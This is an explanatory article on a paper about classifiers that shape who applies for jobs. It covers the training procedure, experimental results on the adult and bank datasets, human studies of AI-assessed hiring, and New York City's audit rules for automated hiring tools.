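for each random start:
    set the classifier's parameters to random noise
    repeat 30,000 times:
        for each candidate i:
            s_i = the classifier's score for x_i
            ŷ_i = 1 if s_i > 0, otherwise 0
            ỹ_i = sigmoid(s_i)
        for each group z, summing over its members:
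            B_z = (1/c') · Σ (y_i − c')(ŷ_i − ỹ_i)     [constant]
            p_z = Σ y_i·ỹ_i / (Σ ỹ_i − B_z), clipped to [0, 1]
            ã_z = 1 / (1 + (odds(p_z) / odds(c'))^(−T))
        for each candidate i in group z:
            w_i = ã_z / (sum of ã over all candidates)
        J = Σ w_i · loss(y_i, s_i) + λ_app · R_app + λ_par · R_par
        move the parameters a small step against the gradient of J
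    measure induced accuracy on the training data, using hard predictions
keep the classifier with the highest induced accuracy
```

Setting λ_par to zero removes the optional parity penalty. Horowitz and colleagues used linear classifiers, but the procedure works with any classifier whose score is differentiable. Anticipating feature changes restricts the choice of model more. Geary and colleagues point out that the 2021 method for doing so needs a model that is convex in its inputs, which nonlinear models generally are not. Under self-selection, the features stay fixed, and the classifier's precision on a group is enough to predict that group's response.

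Each step used the full training set, which suits the method because a small batch might contain too few members of a group to estimate its precision. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 0.1, and values above 0.5 sometimes made training unstable. The temperature of the application function was 5, and very low temperatures caused training to settle too early. The coefficient on R_app was 1/6, except in the parity version on bank, where it was 1/64. The parity coefficient was 100 on bank and rose from 8 to 16 on adult as the test cost increased. Performance was not very sensitive to the exact coefficients.

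Even with suitable settings, training can end at a poor classifier because the strategic objective is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Naïve training of a linear classifier is a convex problem and avoids this. From some starting points, strategic training first raised the precision of a group that the classifier could not predict well, and it never recovered.

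The weights may explain this. When every group's precision is far below the test cost, a temperature of 5 makes each group's weight per member roughly proportional to the fifth power of its odds of precision. A group with a precision of 0.30 then gets about 3.5 times as much weight per member as one with 0.25, so a small and possibly accidental lead can decide which group training favours. Once that group applies, another group whose precision is still 0.3 has an application value of about 0.0002 at a test cost of 0.7, so the objective hardly responds to changes in the second group, even if the classifier could eventually have predicted it better.

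Non-convexity is common in strategic classification. Hikri and Rosenfeld note that the strategic hinge, a loss function for settings where people change their features, is differentiable but not necessarily convex. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a locally best classifier in the standard game unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. That result concerns feature changes, so it does not settle how hard the problem is when people choose whether to apply.

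Horowitz and colleagues reduce the risk of a bad start by training several times from random initializations, 5 on the adult dataset and 10 on bank, and keeping the classifier with the highest induced accuracy on the training data. Each run takes 20 to 30 minutes on adult and 30 to 45 on bank. Done one after another, the runs for a single classifier take around 2 hours on adult and 5 to 7.5 hours on bank.

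## What the experiments found and how realistic the setting is

Horowitz and colleagues compared naïve, semi-strategic and strategic learning on two public datasets, adult and bank. Neither dataset records applications, so the team treated an existing yes-or-no label as the qualification and used the application rule to simulate who would apply.

### Real records, simulated candidates

The adult data come from the 1994 US census. A person counts as qualified if they earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are four racial categories. White people made up 86% of the records, so Horowitz and colleagues removed three quarters of the white people's records at random. That left 16,045 people, of whom 9,726 were white.

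The bank data come from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. A customer counts as qualified if they signed up for a term deposit, a savings product, and the groups are ten occupations. Only 12% of customers signed up, and training sometimes ended with a classifier that rejected everyone. Horowitz and colleagues therefore removed 30% of the customers who had not signed up, which raised the share who had signed up to 16%. They also report results for the original data.

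The team randomly split each dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing. They averaged the results over ten such splits, for test costs from 0.65 to 0.85. Besides the three main approaches, they tested two restricted versions of strategic learning. One hides group membership from the classifier, and the other does the same and adds the penalty for violating statistical parity.

The simulated candidates follow exactly the rule that strategic training anticipates, and the firm knows their test cost. The experiments can therefore show whether the training method works when candidates behave as the model assumes, but not whether real people behave that way. The firm's training data also include a label for everyone, which a real employer would lack. In the hiring process the paper describes, a firm learns whether someone is qualified only if that person applies, passes screening and takes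 the test.

### Higher accuracy on fewer people

The table gives induced accuracy, with the average number of groups that apply in brackets.

| Method | Adult, cost 0.7 | Adult, cost 0.8 | Bank, cost 0.7 | Bank, cost 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 85.2% (3.0 of 4) | 87.8% (0.1 of 4) | 80.9% (5.4 of 10) | No applicants |
| Semi-strategic | 87.4% (2.1) | 90.1% (1.2) | 90.0% (1.5) | 86.4% (2.4) |
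| Strategic | 91.1% (1.1) | 90.5% (1.0) | 90.1% (1.8) | 88.7% (1.1) |
| Strategic, group hidden | 86.0% (2.5) | 89.0% (1.0) | 87.9% (6.7) | 87.0% (1.5) |
| Strategic, parity penalty | 86.5% (0.6) | 88.5% (0.4) | 87.3% (0.9) | 88.2% (1.3) |

On the adult data at a cost of 0.7, strategic learning is 5.9 percentage points more accurate than naïve learning. But the two accuracies are measured on different people, since about three groups apply under naïve learning and about one under strategic learning. Some groups are easier to classify than others, so the gap does not show that the strategic classifier classifies any given person more accurately.

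On the bank data, the naïve classifier's accuracy depends heavily on who applies. Naïve training doesn't use the test cost, so the classifier stays the same when the cost changes. But its induced accuracy, which is measured on those who apply, falls from 87.4% at a cost of 0.65, where 9.1 of the ten groups apply on average, to 76.7% at a cost of 0.725, where 2.3 do.

In a typical run on the bank data, the strategic classifier attracted two of the ten groups. It was highly accurate on the first, which was the largest of the ten and dominated the average. The second was much smaller, and the classifier had lower accuracy but high precision on it. As the test cost rose, strategic training raised the precision for both groups so that it stayed above the cost.

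Horowitz and colleagues write that strategic learning achieves the highest induced accuracy in every setting. That is true of the four settings in the table, although at a cost of 0.7 on the bank data its lead over semi-strategic learning is 0.1 points, with standard errors of 0.4. It is not true of every setting in the appendix. On the adult data, strategic learning leads semi-strategic learning at all nine costs, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. On the bank data, semi-strategic learning is ahead at costs of 0.725 (90.5% against 90.1%) and 0.75 (90.0% against 89.8%). On the original bank data, it is ahead at the three lowest costs, by up to half a point.

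These shortfalls are small, but the best strategic classifier should never score lower than the others on this measure, because strategic training can produce any classifier that the other methods can. On the original bank data at a cost of 0.75, even the version with the parity penalty scores higher than the unrestricted one, at 92.4% against 91.8%. Either training missed the best classifier despite several random starts, or the classifier it found did less well on new data. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that semi-strategic learning also has an advantage, because it sets its threshold using actual induced accuracy, while strategic training has to use a smooth approximation.

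### Who pays for the accuracy

Horowitz and colleagues define social cost as the share of qualified people, across all groups, who do not apply. It is high under strategic learning because few groups apply. When only one group applies, at least 39% of all candidates stay away on the adult data, and at least 78% on the original bank data. Under naïve learning, every group on the adult data applies at an application cost of 0.65, so the social cost starts at zero. It rises as groups drop out.

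The social cost measure leaves out qualified people who apply and fail the screening, so a classifier that attracted everyone and passed only one person in each group would have a social cost of zero.

Hiding group membership reduces the social harm when the test is cheap. On the bank data, at a test cost of 0.7, it raises the number of groups that apply from 1.8 to 6.7 but lowers induced accuracy by 2.2 points. At a cost of 0.8, it raises the number of groups only from 1.1 to 1.5.

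The parity penalty does not help in the same way. On the adult data, fewer than one group applies on average at every cost except 0.85, so at those costs some splits had no applicants. At a cost of 0.675 the average is 0.2 groups, so at least eight of the ten splits had no applicants, and the reported accuracy of 86.4% comes from at most two splits. The paper puts results in brackets when some splits had no applicants, but it does not bracket these.

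Horowitz and colleagues also check whether the penalty makes groups apply in order of base rate, as they should under Proposition 6. They rank the groups by precision and by base rate and report r², the squared correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match perfectly. On the adult data, r² falls from 0.85 at a cost of 0.7 to 0.20 at a cost of 0.85, and on the bank data it stays between 0.34 and 0.46. The high values are weaker evidence than they look, because there are only four groups and squaring hides whether the rankings agree or are reversed. Nor do the low values show that the penalty failed, since parity alone does not guarantee the order.

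### How real applicants respond to screening

Experiments with people support the paper's starting point that screening can change who applies. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. The researchers told applicants they had passed a first stage and randomly assigned them a next step. The share who completed that step was 85% for those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 68% for those invited to a live online interview, and 40% for those asked to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present.

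Recorded interviews deterred strong applicants too. Among those whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link, but only 44% completed a recorded interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Telling people that AI rather than a human would assess their answers lowered completion by 3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These people had already applied, so the experiment measures whether they continued. Everyone who continues must record the interview, whether or not they pass, so the effort is more like a cost of applying than the paper's test cost. With such a cost, candidates need to consider their chance of passing as well as precision.

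A follow-up survey suggests that they do. Avery and colleagues showed each of 606 people with relevant skills one of two hypothetical interview invitations. Those invited to a recorded interview thought 35% of applicants had been invited, compared with 21% among those invited to a live one. They also rated the process as less fair. People who thought more applicants had been invited, or that the process was less fair, said they were less likely to complete the interview.

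*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) studied more directly how people decide whether to apply. In an online experiment, 1,191 people in Britain wrote short job applications and then chose whether to enter them in a contest. Entering paid £16 if the application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, while staying out paid £4. Each person made this choice four times, for evaluation by a human, by the language model GPT-4o and by two combinations of them. Replacing the human with GPT-4o reduced the share of men who entered from 33.1% to 29.9%, and the share of women from 33.4% to 28.8%.

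Someone who cared only about expected earnings would enter if their chance of ranking first was at least 25%. One of the four applications ranks first whoever evaluates them, so the average chance is always 25%, and switching to AI could improve some people's chances only by worsening others'. The lower application rates therefore suggest that people reacted to the evaluator itself or misjudged their chances. The application rule doesn't allow for either.

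The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that candidates know nothing useful about themselves. Among women who had earlier chosen to compete in an arithmetic contest, the chance of winning was 9 percentage points higher for those who applied for human evaluation than for those who did not. If stronger members of a group are more likely to apply, the applicants do not represent their group, and the firm's published precision will be too low for them.

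Other people judged themselves inaccurately. Men who had chosen to compete expected GPT-4o to give them 6.8 out of 10 and received 4.7. Women who had chosen not to compete expected 5.9 and received 6.2. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that overconfidence led competitive men with poor chances to apply for human evaluation, but the men who applied did not have significantly worse chances than those who did not.

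AI does not always discourage people, including women, from applying. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment in technology, in which using AI more than doubled women's share of top applicants in some cases. Irlenbusch and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Edwin Ip, which found that qualified women were less likely to apply when they knew that an algorithm might be biased, and that a gender-blind version reversed this effect.

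That finding is the closest to the paper's mechanism, in which published facts about a classifier determine who applies. None of these experiments gave candidates both the classifier's precision for their group and a known test cost, so the application rule remains untested.

### What employers have to publish

Candidates can follow the rule only if someone publishes precision by group. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, comes close to requiring the kind of disclosure the paper describes. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public.

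But the audits report a different number. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, say the audits must include the number of candidates, the selection or scoring rate for each category, and impact ratios, which compare those rates. In an example from the city's rules, as published by American Legal Publishing, a tool that screens CVs selects 48% of men (667 of 1,390) and 47% of women (555 of 1,181), for an impact ratio of 0.979.

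Candidates cannot use these selection rates to decide whether to apply, because in the paper's model that decision depends on precision. An auditor could not calculate precision from selection records alone, because precision depends on how people perform after screening.

The audit in the example also covers only people who applied. If a tool's reputation keeps most women away, the few who apply may still pass at the same rate as men, and the impact ratio will look fine. Horowitz and colleagues warn about this false appearance of fairness. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender, whereas the groups in Horowitz and colleagues' paper could be occupations or any other category for which a firm publishes figures.

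Many applicants may not see even these numbers. According to the New York State Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), job applicants often do not know that AI tools are screening them. The Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the enforcement gaps and new notice requirements in Illinois. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

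Horowitz and colleagues take the published statistics as given, but they suggest regulators could influence who applies by choosing which statistics firms must reveal. They leave open which would work best.

### Candidates who misjudge the odds

Most research on irrational responses to classifiers concerns people who alter their features. In a user study, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, 2024) found that people underestimated the most important feature and overestimated the least important one. Adding features or making their weights less equal increased the error. In their theoretical model, such mistakes can help or harm the firm.

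*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated people who followed chatbots' advice on which features to improve. On average, their scores rose about as much as the standard rational model predicts, or more, though the advice varied more from person to person. The study had no human participants, and Xie and colleagues say that how well the standard model fits reality is an open question.

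Two projects from 2026 use prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) combines reference points, distorted judgements of probability and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Philipp (2026), from Rosenfeld's group, showed in a master's thesis seminar, *Behavioral Strategic Classification*, that high reference points can make a classifier more accurate because people put in more effort, though the extra effort burdens them. Both projects study people who change their features rather than people who decide whether to apply.

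The application rule is easy to extend in the same direction. If a candidate gives losses λ times the weight of gains, applying is worthwhile when

prc_z · (1 − c) ≥ λ · (1 − prc_z) · c,

which means that precision must be at least λc / (1 − c + λc). With a test cost of 0.7 and losses that count double, the required precision rises from 0.70 to about 0.82. A strategic firm that expected rational candidates might aim for a precision of 0.75, including the safety margin from training, and would get no applicants from that group.

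Overconfident candidates would cause the opposite problem. Suppose a strategic firm tries to exclude a group by passing everyone in it. If 16% of the group is qualified and some members apply anyway, the classifier will be wrong about roughly 84% of them, and the firm will have to test them all.

### Scarce jobs and a single round

Horowitz and colleagues assume that candidates are rational and have no private information. They also limit the work mostly to markets with few jobs and many qualified people, such as those for academic and executive posts, where a firm can accept losing good candidates as long as the ones it hires are good.

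That limit fits awkwardly with the model, in which the firm hires everyone who passes the test. If jobs are scarce, a qualified candidate may still lose to another, so the chance of being hired depends on how many others apply. The survey by Avery and colleagues suggests that people take this into account. If jobs are plentiful, candidates need to worry less about rivals, but a firm that attracts only one group out of ten may not fill its vacancies.

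The model also covers only one round of hiring, and Horowitz and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work. Over repeated rounds, a firm that retrained on its own applicants would have no new records from the groups it had deterred. It would have to estimate precision for those groups from old data, even if the people in them had changed.
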